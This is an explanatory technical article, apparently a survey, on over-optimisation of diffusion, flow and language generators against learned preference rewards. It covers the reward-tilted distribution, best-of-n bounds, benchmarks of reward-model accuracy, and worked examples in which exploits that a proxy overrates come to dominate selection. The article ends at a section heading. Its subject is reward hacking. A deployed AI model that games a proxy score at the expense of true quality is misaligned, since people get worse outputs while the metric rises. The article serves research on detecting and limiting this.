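# Over-optimisation of generative models against learned preference rewards

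## Generators, learned rewards and what steering aims at

Image generators produce both good and bad pictures from the same prompt. To get more of the good ones, developers train a second model to predict which of two pictures a person would prefer, then steer the generator toward pictures that the second model scores highly. They do the same with video and text. If they steer too hard, the score keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

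Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure here is the proxy reward, the learned score that a sampler or training run optimises in place of true quality, which usually means human judgement. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where true quality stops rising or begins to fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also give a stricter definition, under which more proxy reward has to lower true reward. The wider definition is more useful in practice, since on a plateau the outputs are already drifting away from the original generator without improving in true quality.

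### From noise to an image

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. A diffusion model starts from pure random noise and removes it in steps. Training runs the other way. The developer takes a real image X₀ and mixes in Gaussian noise Z,

Xₜ = aₜX₀ + σₜZ,

and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, shows why this is enough. The best prediction of the noise is, up to a scale factor, the score: the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable (formally, the gradient of the log-density). The score in turn gives the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, by a result called Tweedie's identity. A half-finished image therefore always comes with a rough forecast of the finished one, and many steering methods depend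 on that forecast.

To generate an image, the sampler takes a small step along the score, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. A deterministic variant leaves out the fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the image. Lu shows that, with an exact score, both produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. Flow models also sample deterministically. The network supplies a velocity bₜ(x), and the sampler follows dx/dt = bₜ(x) from noise at t = 0 to an image at t = 1. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) ran FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image flow model, for 28 steps per image.

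The pretrained generator, before any steering, is the base model. Its outputs follow some distribution p(x), flaws included.

### A reward fitted to human choices

Nobody can write down a formula for a good picture, so developers collect comparisons. A person looks at two images made for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each image a reward r and sets the probability that image i beats image j at

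P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/β)).

Two images with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. The constant β is a noise scale, and the larger it is, the less the choices depend on the difference in reward. With β = 1, an image that leads by one point is chosen 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points 95%. Fitting a reward model means adjusting a network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in reward, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a reward of 2 has meaning only relative to the rewards of other images.

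In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. They used the logistic loss to train a reward model on these pairs, building on BLIP, a pretrained network for images and text. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained the reward model PickScore on 583,747 choices by users of a web application, who wrote their own prompts and chose between two images. PickScore compares the prompt with each image through CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. Kirstain and colleagues apply a softmax to the two images' scores, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula, and count a tie as half a win for each image. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, used the same softmax to train HPSv2 on 798,090 choices among images from nine generators and a set of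 real photographs. A newer scorer, *HPSv3* (2025), predicted choices better than all three on every test set in its own comparison.

All of these choices concern images that nobody had yet optimised against the reward in question. For other kinds of images, the fitted score is an extrapolation, and steering moves the generator towards those images.

### The reward-tilted distribution

The simplest aim would be the highest possible expected reward. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, warn that this aim disregards the base model altogether. Its solution puts all the probability on whichever image scores highest, however odd that image may be. Most steering methods therefore charge a price for leaving the base model. The price is the KL divergence between the steered distribution q and the base distribution p,

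KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)],

where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when the two agree and grows as q concentrates on images that p seldom produces. The aim is now to maximise

E_q[r(x)] − KL(q‖p)/λ,

in which the guidance strength λ sets how heavily the reward counts against closeness to the base model. The best q is the reward-tilted distribution

π(x) = p(x) exp(λr(x)) / Z,

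with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, as Lu gives it, is short. For any q, putting in the definition of π gives

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖p) − λE_q[r(x)] + log Z,

and rearranging gives

E_q[r(x)] − KL(q‖p)/λ = (log Z − KL(q‖π))/λ.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the right-hand side is largest when q = π.

At λ = 0 the formula returns the base model. Each additional point of reward multiplies an image's weight by exp(λ), but an image that the base model cannot produce still has zero probability. Notation varies (Lu writes β for λ, and Kim and colleagues write 1/α), but the target is much the same across the field, and recent work such as *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) starts from it.

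Sampling from π is hard because the reward applies to finished images while the sampler works on half-finished ones. Lu derives the exact correction. At each noise level the sampler should add to the score the gradient of log hₜ(x), where

hₜ(x) = E[exp(λr(X₀)) | Xₜ = x]

is the average exponentiated reward over all the finished images to which the current state might lead. For a real generator nobody can compute this average exactly, and much of the variety among steering methods comes from the different ways of approximating it or doing without it.

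### Four ways of steering

Best-of-n leaves the generator unchanged. It draws n independent images from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Xu and colleagues, for instance, show the top-scoring images from 64 candidates per prompt. The method works with any scorer because it needs only finished images and their scores, but it requires n full generations for each output. Its results do not follow π exactly, but n plays a role similar to that of λ, since increasing n optimises the reward more strongly.

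Gradient guidance changes every denoising step. The sampler computes how a small change in the half-finished image would change the reward and adds that gradient, scaled by λ, to the score. This requires a differentiable reward that can be computed for an unfinished image. The usual shortcut is to compute the reward of the single clean image that Tweedie's identity predicts, instead of averaging the reward over the possible final images. Kim and colleagues point out that the prediction is worst early on, when the noise is large. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageReward's scores during a 40-step generation. Every predicted image scored low up to step 15, and the scores separated good final images from bad ones only from about step 30.

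In particle resampling, the sampler generates several images in parallel. From time to time it scores the half-finished images, called particles, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) call their version Feynman-Kac steering in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*. It needs no gradients, so it also works with text diffusion models and non-differentiable rewards. If the weights are chosen correctly, the distribution of its outputs approaches π as the number of particles grows.

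Fine-tuning changes the generator's own weights, after which a steered image takes no more computation than an ordinary one. Some methods use reinforcement learning, which needs only the value of the reward, while others send the reward's gradient back into the network. Xu and colleagues used the gradient. They ran the denoising to a random step between 30 and 40, predicted the finished image from there, and adjusted the weights to raise its ImageReward score, mixing in the original training loss to slow overfitting. Singhal and colleagues object that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and ties a model to one reward, and that several well-known methods include no KL penalty, so π is not their stated target. Kim and colleagues find a different weakness in methods that do include a penalty. Training then minimises KL(q‖π), which can stay fairly small while q misses whole regions of π, so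 the tuned model may stop producing some kinds of image.

### Candidates, particles and look-ahead samples

Papers on steering often report that results improve with "more particles" or "more samples". Three different numbers can lie behind such a phrase.

Independent candidates are complete generations that never affect one another, as in best-of-n. Interacting particles also run in parallel, but whether each survives depends on the others' scores. Look-ahead samples are guesses at the finished image, all drawn from one half-finished image. The sampler averages exp(λr) over them to estimate hₜ, then discards them. Papers do not name these three consistently. Singhal and colleagues count best-of-n among particle methods, so their "particles" may or may not interact. Dandapanthula and Boffi use "particles" for look-ahead samples, while *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026)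 calls these N Monte Carlo samples and uses "particle" for the half-finished images that a sampler retains or discards.

One system can use all three. Four independent runs, each with eight interacting particles and two look-ahead samples per particle, need 64 reward evaluations at every scoring step and may deliver a single image. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the number of reward evaluations, but the effects differ. More independent candidates increase the optimisation pressure on the reward. More interacting particles bring the output closer to a fixed target. More look-ahead samples improve the estimate of hₜ, but slowly, because a few rare guesses with high rewards can dominate the average. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) describes the resulting guidance as biased for any finite number of samples, though correct in the limit. A finding that eight particles were enough is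 hard to interpret without knowing which count it refers to.

### Sampler error and reward error

Steering can go wrong in two ways. Sampler error is the gap between what a method generates and the reward-tilted distribution it aims at. Reward error is the gap between the proxy reward and true quality.

Reward error can do substantial damage even when sampling is perfect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1% of a base model's images have garish colours, that people dislike these images, and that the reward model scores them three points above all the others. They make up 17% of the tilted distribution at λ = 1, 80% at λ = 2 and 99% at λ = 3, and a perfect sampler would produce them in these proportions. A less accurate sampler that produced fewer of them would please people more, so improving the sampler can lower true quality.

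Extra computation reduces only sampler error. In particle methods, Lu writes, more particles, more frequent resampling or a better estimate of hₜ "reduces the variance of the correction rather than changing its target". Reward error is part of the target, so adding particles does not reduce it. A developer can reduce it with better preference data or a better reward model, or limit its influence with a smaller λ. Best-of-n fits this scheme less neatly, because a larger n also changes the distribution the method arrives at.

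Sampler error can also produce the symptoms of reward hacking, even when the reward has no flaw. Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed a case with a Gaussian base distribution and a quadratic reward, where they could calculate the correct tilted distribution and compare the sampler's output with it. Guidance with a single look-ahead sample moved the average output too far toward the reward's peak at every strength, and past the peak at higher strengths. It also left the outputs too close together, slightly at low strengths and by a growing factor as the strength rose. Because the reward was exact by construction, these errors came from the estimate of hₜ, and a better reward model would not have reduced them.

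Sampler error can be measured only against a target that one can calculate, which in practice means toy distributions like this one. To measure reward error, one needs something closer to true quality than the proxy is. Human raters are the obvious choice, but they are expensive. Gao and colleagues, who studied language models, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and could then calculate the "true" score at any stage of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold reward of 70 billion parameters.

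Work on images often relies on an easier check, the held-out reward, which is a second reward model that the method did not optimise. If the proxy rises and the held-out reward does not, the gain is probably not real. A rise in both is harder to interpret. For example, PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on different people's choices, but both are fine-tuned versions of the same large variant of CLIP, so if one scores an image too highly, the other may well do the same.

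## How well learned rewards track human judgement

A rising proxy reward shows only that the optimisation is working. To measure whether the outputs have improved, researchers use human raters, a gold reward model, a held-out reward, an independent classifier or, increasingly, a general-purpose AI model as a judge. Each of these can miss a real change in quality.

### Ways of measuring true quality

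Human ratings are the closest measure of the preferences that a learned reward approximates. Raters usually compare two images made for the same prompt, one from before optimisation and one from after, without knowing which is which. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) trained an image generator on the gradient of its own reward model, then ran such a comparison on 400 prompts. Professional annotators marked each new image as better than the old one, about the same, or worse. The share marked better exceeded the share marked worse by 41.3 percentage points.

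Human raters are less reliable when the outputs are similar. In *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of videos in which one clip was a deliberately degraded version of the other or came from a weaker generator. They gave the expected answer for 96.4% of all pairs, but for only 84% of pairs in which both clips came from the same generator and the worse one was made in 8 denoising steps instead of 50. A small panel can therefore miss a modest change in quality.

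A gold reward model costs far less per judgement than human raters, but it is also a learned model, and its accuracy on the unusual outputs that heavy steering produces is rarely known. If it shares an error with the proxy, both scores can rise because of that error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

A held-out reward has the same weakness, even when it does not share a pretrained encoder with the proxy. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave reward models one image and two captions, one right and one wrong, and checked which caption scored higher. On WhatsUp, a test where the captions differ in the position of an object, CLIP chose correctly 48.9% of the time, HPSv2 50.0%, PickScore 50.6% and ImageReward 52.0%. All four are close to the 50% expected by chance, including ImageReward, which uses BLIP instead of CLIP. If steering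 on PickScore put objects on the wrong side of the picture, none of the other three scores would reliably reflect the error.

An independent classifier measures something narrower than human preference. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and arrangement. It doesn't rely on preference data, so it is unlikely to repeat a reward model's mistakes about style, but it also doesn't measure style or anything else outside its list. Optimising for such a check alone can make images worse. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, purely on a checklist of yes/no questions about the requested content. The resulting images lost detail, and an AI judge preferred them to the base model's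 in only 36.6% of comparisons.

That judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that compared each pair of images in both orders and chose the better one. Such judges are cheap and flexible, but they do not always agree. Ban and colleagues repeated the comparisons with GPT-5.4. A generator trained only on their own preference reward had a win rate against the base model of 50.7% under Gemini and 41.7% under GPT-5.4. For a generator trained only on PickScore, the win rates were 46.1% and 51.7%, so the two judges ranked the rewards in opposite orders.

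Ban and colleagues therefore also entered their final models on Arena, a public site where users vote between images without knowing which model made them. The best FLUX.2-dev version, trained on a combination of rewards, scored 1202, against 1133 for the base model. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. These votes are much stronger evidence than an AI judge's verdict. Their one weakness is that the preference reward was trained on Arena votes, so the voters came from the same public whose taste the reward imitates.

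### The TIA2 benchmark

In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) measured how well the reward models of the time matched human labels. Their benchmark, TIA2, concerns text-image alignment, meaning whether the picture shows what the prompt asks for. It has 550 prompts: 100 varied prompts from existing collections, 150 that ask for one to six objects of a single kind ("three deer"), and 300 that ask for two different objects ("a cat and a dog"). The researchers generated 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1, for a total of 27,500. Three annotators labelled each image good or bad, and by majority vote only 41.6% were good.

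The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. A perfect scorer reaches 1 and a random one 0.5.

| Prompt set | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied (100 prompts) | 0.671 | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Counting (150 prompts) | 0.595 | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Two objects (300 prompts) | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |

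Training on human choices helped, since ImageReward and PickScore beat plain CLIP on every set. Counting remained a weak point, and results on some prompts were much worse than the set's average. Across the 25 kinds of object, ImageReward's AUROC averaged about 0.84 for prompts asking for two of them and about 0.51 for six. For six airplanes it was 0.14, so images people labelled bad usually scored higher than those they labelled good.

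TextNorm, in the last column, is the researchers' own correction. It starts from the observation that a high reward means little if the same image would score just as high with a different caption. For a prompt c₀, a language model or a simple rule writes m contrasting prompts c₁, …, cₘ with similar wording and a different meaning, such as "three dogs" for "two dogs". The reward model scores the image x with every prompt, and a softmax turns the scores into a number between 0 and 1:

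r_norm(c₀, x) = exp(r(c₀, x)/τ) / [exp(r(c₀, x)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(r(cᵢ, x)/τ)].

The temperature τ sets how sharply the formula responds to differences between the scores. In one of the paper's examples, ImageReward gives a picture 0.38 for the prompt "a deer and an orange" and 1.10 for "a deer" alone, which suggests that the orange is missing or hard to recognise. With three more captions and τ = 1, the normalised reward is 0.20, the same as each of five equally plausible captions would get, so it provides no evidence that the picture matches the full prompt.

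The version of TextNorm in the table also combines two reward models, ImageReward and PickScore. For the two-object prompts it averages their normalised scores, and for the other sets it subtracts a penalty when they disagree. Combining the models accounts for most of the gain. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764, normalisation with suitable prompts raised it to 0.780, and adding the second model raised it to 0.822. Normalising against random prompts lowered it to 0.641. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also tuned the temperature and the penalty lightly on the benchmark's own labels, so the table probably overstates TextNorm's performance somewhat.

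The researchers then optimised against the rewards in a best-of-n test on 90 of the prompts, picking images from pools of 16, 64 and 256 candidates. With BLIP-2, the least accurate scorer, the chosen images got worse as the pool grew. ImageReward sometimes picked images in which an object was only partly visible, and some of CLIP's choices from larger pools looked less realistic. The evidence for this decline is a set of example images. The human ratings compared different rewards at the same n. In these ratings, TextNorm's choices won on alignment two to three times as often as they lost against those of ImageReward and PickScore, and their image quality was about equal or slightly lower.

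Kim, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each reward, both by supervised training on the ten highest-scoring of 100 images per prompt and by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the generator keeps producing new images and learns from their scores. Three annotators compared the results on 60 sets of four images. After supervised training, the annotators preferred TextNorm's images on alignment about twice as often as the alternatives, and rated their quality as comparable or slightly better. After RL, the advantage in alignment was larger, but image quality fell.

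The researchers attribute the loss to the labels. They had told annotators to judge alignment first and to consider image quality only where it was bad enough to affect alignment. They used those labels to choose TextNorm's settings, and RL, the more powerful optimiser, may have improved alignment at the expense of image quality. If the final evaluation had also measured only alignment, RL would have appeared to have no drawbacks.

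### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Public scorers have improved only slowly at predicting which of two images for the same prompt people prefer. Su and colleagues tested them on the test set of ImageRewardDB, the comparisons that Xu and colleagues collected for ImageReward. CLIP agreed with the human choice 57.1% of the time, PickScore 61.6%, ImageReward 65.1% and HPSv2 65.7%. HPSv3, a far larger model trained on more than a million pairs, reached 66.8%. Disagreement among people limits how high these figures can go, and Su and colleagues cite agreement between annotators as low as 73% in preference data.

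HPSv3 is much better than its predecessors at judging where objects are (85.9% on WhatsUp), but preference training lowered its average score across eight tests of composition, position and counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general vision-language model it was trained from, averaged 89.4%, while HPSv3 averaged 76.5%. Su and colleagues attribute the loss to the form of the training data. Two images for one prompt usually differ in style, polish and content at once, so a model can predict many choices from polish alone. When they trained a generator on HPSv3 and asked it for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced a photorealistic portrait on black. They therefore added training pairs that share one image and differ in the caption, so polish cannot predict the choice. A model of 2 billion parameters trained this way roughly matched HPSv3 on human choices (66.3%). It was also the best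 selector in a GenEval test, reaching 78.1% when picking from 50 FLUX.1-schnell images per prompt, against 75.7% for the next best scorer.

Average accuracy can also hide the fact that a scorer is wrong more often than right on one kind of comparison. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on MJ-Bench, which tests alignment, safety and visual artefacts separately. Excluding ties, PickScore was right on 64.6% of alignment pairs and 89.6% of artefact pairs, but only 42.2% of safety pairs, so it gave the unsafe image the higher score in most of those pairs. ImageReward and HPSv2.1 also fell below 50% on safety. Zhou and colleagues' own model, trained separately for each purpose, scored 67.5% on alignment, 94.3% on artefacts and 93.6% on safety.

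Some recent reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes one with 8 billion parameters that beats all the open scalar scorers in its comparison on three benchmarks and comes close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jin and colleagues report the highest agreement with people, 89.6% of pairs, for a 27-billion-parameter model. This figure is not directly comparable with the 67% figure because the test sets differ. Jin and colleagues used their own images, collected several ratings for each, dropped the highest and lowest, and left out ties. The untrained model already scored 74.4% on this set. *RubricRM* (2026) also reports mismatched images and wrong preference labels in the widely used public benchmark GenAI-Bench.

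Video reward models are further behind human judgement. Li and colleagues tested nine of them on 8,000 pairs of clips constructed so that the better one was known. The best model, VideoReward, averaged 73.3% accuracy, against 96.4% for people. The gap was widest when the researchers cut a clip into six segments and shuffled them, which changes the order of events but leaves every frame intact. People recognised the original every time, while VideoReward scored it higher in 60.8% of cases. Six of the nine models did no better than chance on this test. Showing the models more frames substantially improved only VideoReward, which still reached 66.1%.

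Other video tests support the same conclusion. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests whether videos show plausible consequences, the strongest AI judge agreed with people on 74.35% of pairs, ties excluded. *VA-Judger* (2026) tested the video scorer VideoAlign on clips with sound. VideoAlign matched human choices on 62.25% of easy pairs, 53.20% of harder ones, and 48.40% of pairs from generators absent from the benchmark's training data. The human raters judged picture and sound together, which may explain some of the disagreement.

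### Accuracy at the top of the ranking

All these percentages are averages over the pairs in a test set. Steering depends on the few outputs with the highest scores, and errors on those outputs barely affect the average. Suppose that one image in 1,000 has a defect that makes the reward model score it above every image without the defect. About 0.2% of random pairs would include such an image, so the defect would lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a sampler that keeps the highest-scoring of 16 images would return a defective one 1.6% of the time, and one that keeps the highest-scoring of 256 would do so 23% of the time.

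TIA2 contains a real, if milder, example. Besides AUROC, Kim, Jeong and colleagues computed average precision for the five highest-scoring images per prompt, which measures how many of them people had labelled good, with more weight on the first ranks. On counting prompts, ImageReward scores clearly higher than CLIP by AUROC (0.657 against 0.595) but slightly lower on the top five (0.611 against 0.622). On the varied prompts, ImageReward scores higher than PickScore by AUROC but lower on the top five (0.755 against 0.779). The differences are small, but anyone using AUROC to choose a reward for best-of-n would have picked the wrong one in both cases.

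Test pairs are also easier than the choices a sampler has to make. Many benchmarks pair outputs from different generators, and one generator is often better. Li and colleagues found that the names of the two generators alone predict 74.1% of the labels in GenAI-Bench. A best-of-n sampler draws all its candidates from a single generator, so the generator's identity can't help rank them. The candidates near the top are also likely to be close in quality, which makes them harder to tell apart. The untrained model that scored 74.4% on all of Jin and colleagues' pairs scored 95.4% on those where human ratings differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

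Fine-tuning goes further, since it produces images unlike anything in the preference data. Ban and colleagues trained their preference reward on about 5 million Arena votes, many times the data behind PickScore. When they optimised FLUX.2-dev against it alone, the reward kept rising while quality, as judged by Gemini, levelled off and then declined. The best checkpoint only matched the base model, and faithfulness to the prompt fell below the base model's and kept falling. With a second generator, Ideogram 4, the same approach won 26.6% of comparisons. More votes still helped when the researchers combined the preference reward with checklists. The trained generator's win rate rose from 53.7% with a reward model built on 10,000 votes to 64.2% with one built on the full set.

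### When the more accurate judge trains the worse generator

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether reward models that are more accurate on ordinary samples also produce better generators, using language models that write stories. Generative reward models are language models that output their judgements as text. The paper compared one kind that names the better of two stories immediately with another that reasons first.

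The researchers began with pairs of stories from Reddit, where readers' votes indicate which story is better. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to label more pairs, and trained smaller proxy judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. They used each proxy to train a story generator by online DPO, in which the generator writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and an update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the rejected one. The gold judge compared the stories throughout, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

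The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test pairs at every size, but they were usually worse at training generators. In seven of eight matched settings, the generator trained by the immediate judge reached the higher peak rating, though only five of the eight differences were clearly distinguishable from zero. Generators trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. One of them peaked at 803 and ended at 501, below the 542 of a generator whose judge had received no preference training. Even within the training of a single reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy was a better trainer than a later one with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment does not show that reasoning caused the worse results.

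These results depend on the gold judge, whose limits Raychev and colleagues acknowledge. Its 79% agreement with readers was measured on stories written by people, not on those written by the trained generators. The gold judge, the proxies and the generators all belong to one model family, Qwen3, and the gold judge, like the more successful proxies, gives its verdict without reasoning. On unfamiliar stories, both may rely on preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models. Part of the immediate judges' advantage would then come from their similarity to the gold judge rather than from better writing. The same doubt applies to the finding that the gold rating rose when the researchers loosened the constraint keeping the generator near its starting point.

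As a check, the researchers took the best-rated stories from two of the settings and had a different judge compare 80 pairs. The generators trained by immediate judges won 42 of them, which is consistent with no advantage. The second judge was also a Qwen3 model, and no people took part.

In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the generator trained with the immediate judge opened with the same line. The gold judge had rated these stories above those from the generator trained with the reasoning judge. It compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so its ratings do not account for repetition across prompts.

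## Why picking the best of n samples can lower true quality

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to steer a generator and the easiest to analyse. A larger n never lowers the expected proxy reward of the chosen output, but true quality may rise or fall, depending on how good the base model's highest-scoring outputs actually are.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

The KL divergence between the outputs of best-of-n and those of the base model has a simple upper bound:

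KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base model, we rank everything the base model could produce for a prompt by proxy reward and give each output a percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates lies below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the selected output's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹. An output at percentile u is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n as under the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs, log n + (n − 1)E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

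The formula gives 1.40 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 8.21 for n = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

This derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. Gao and colleagues used the formula as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound. The formula is too high when the base model can produce the same output twice. If the top-scoring output has a probability of one in 10,000, the true divergence approaches log 10,000 ≈ 9.21 as n increases, while the formula keeps growing.

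### Noise that halves the gain

Suppose that the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with variance 1. Half of the variation in the proxy then comes from quality and half from noise. Gao and colleagues derive the consequence: an output that scores x points above average on the proxy is, on average, better by

x × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

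which here is x/2. This holds at every score, including the winner's, so true quality gains exactly half of what the proxy gains. The table gives the gains in standard deviations of true quality.

| n | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true quality | Gain in true quality with a noise-free proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

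A developer who trusted the proxy score would expect twice the true improvement, but would still be right to prefer 1,000 candidates to 100, because true quality keeps rising with n. More noise of this kind would reduce the true improvement to less than half of what the proxy shows, but true quality would still rise.

### Exploits that reverse the gain

Suppose the proxy scores almost all outputs correctly, but the base model very occasionally produces one that the proxy scores too highly.

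| Kind of output | Probability | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9009 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 4 | −5 |

Best-of-n returns an exploit if any candidate is an exploit, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. It returns a good output if at least one candidate is good and none is an exploit, which has probability 0.9999ⁿ − 0.9009ⁿ.

| n | Chance of returning an exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
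|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 2.90 | −2.79 |

With up to 10 candidates, the proxy reward and true quality are almost equal. The proxy reward keeps rising as candidates are added, but true quality peaks at 0.96 near n = 50. By then the pool almost always contains a good output, so further candidates mainly raise the chance of an exploit. From about 1,630 candidates on, picking one output at random would give better results.

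A perfect sampler of the reward-tilted distribution has the same problem, because tilting multiplies the probability of a good output by exp(λ) and the probability of an exploit by exp(4λ).

| λ | Share of exploits | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 1.00 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 84.9% | 3.50 | −4.14 |

Tilting does worse than best-of-n here, and its true quality does not exceed 0.22 at any λ. Tilting depends on the size of the scores, and the exploits score three points above the good outputs. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so its results would be the same whether exploits scored 1.1 or 400. If exploits scored 1.1, tilting at λ = 5 would reach a true quality of 0.93.

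### Whether and where the curve turns

The two examples differ in what happens at the top of the proxy's ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this with a curve Q(u), the average true quality of outputs at proxy percentile u. The expected true quality of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du,

so two reward models that rank outputs identically give identical results. As n grows, the weight nuⁿ⁻¹ moves toward u = 1. With 64 candidates, 47% of the winners already come from the top 1% of the ranking.

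Gui and colleagues prove that V, the expected true quality of the best-of-n sample as n grows, can have no more turning points than Q, the true quality at each proxy percentile. If Q never falls as the percentile rises, best-of-n can't lower expected true quality. In the exploit example, Q is 0 up to the 90.09th percentile, 1 up to the 99.99th and −5 above that. Q therefore rises once and then falls once, and V does the same as n increases.

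If a flaw in the reward affects only the top fraction δ of the ranking, it changes the expected true quality of the best of n samples by at most nδ times the difference between the best and worst possible quality. A flaw in the top 0.01% therefore has little effect at n = 10 but can dominate at n = 10,000, so an experiment with 100 candidates per prompt gives almost no information about it.

The shape of Q at the highest scores depends on how often large errors occur. Gui and colleagues work out the case in which true quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. An extremely high score can then come from high quality, a large error or both, and the most likely explanation depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

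With Gaussian errors, each extra point of error reduces the probability density by a larger factor than the last, so an extreme score is strong evidence of high quality. As n grows, the expected true quality of the highest-scoring sample approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose density is proportional to exp(−|error|/b), each extra point reduces the density by the same factor, and the expected quality levels off below the maximum. If outputs are worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = 1, it never exceeds 0.73. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, extreme errors are common enough to produce extreme scores without high quality. An extreme score then carries almost no information about quality, and the expected quality of the highest-scoring sample falls back to the base model's average.

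The return to average can be very slow. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that true quality clearly declined when errors followed a Student-t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, true quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

True quality can also decline without heavy-tailed errors if the size of the error depends on quality. Suppose the errors are Gaussian but vary more for bad outputs than for good ones. The highest scores then go mostly to the outputs whose errors vary most, and best-of-n ends up selecting worse outputs than random choice. In one such simulation, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. The exploit example is an extreme version, since its error is zero for ordinary and good outputs and nine points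 for the worst ones.

### The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues

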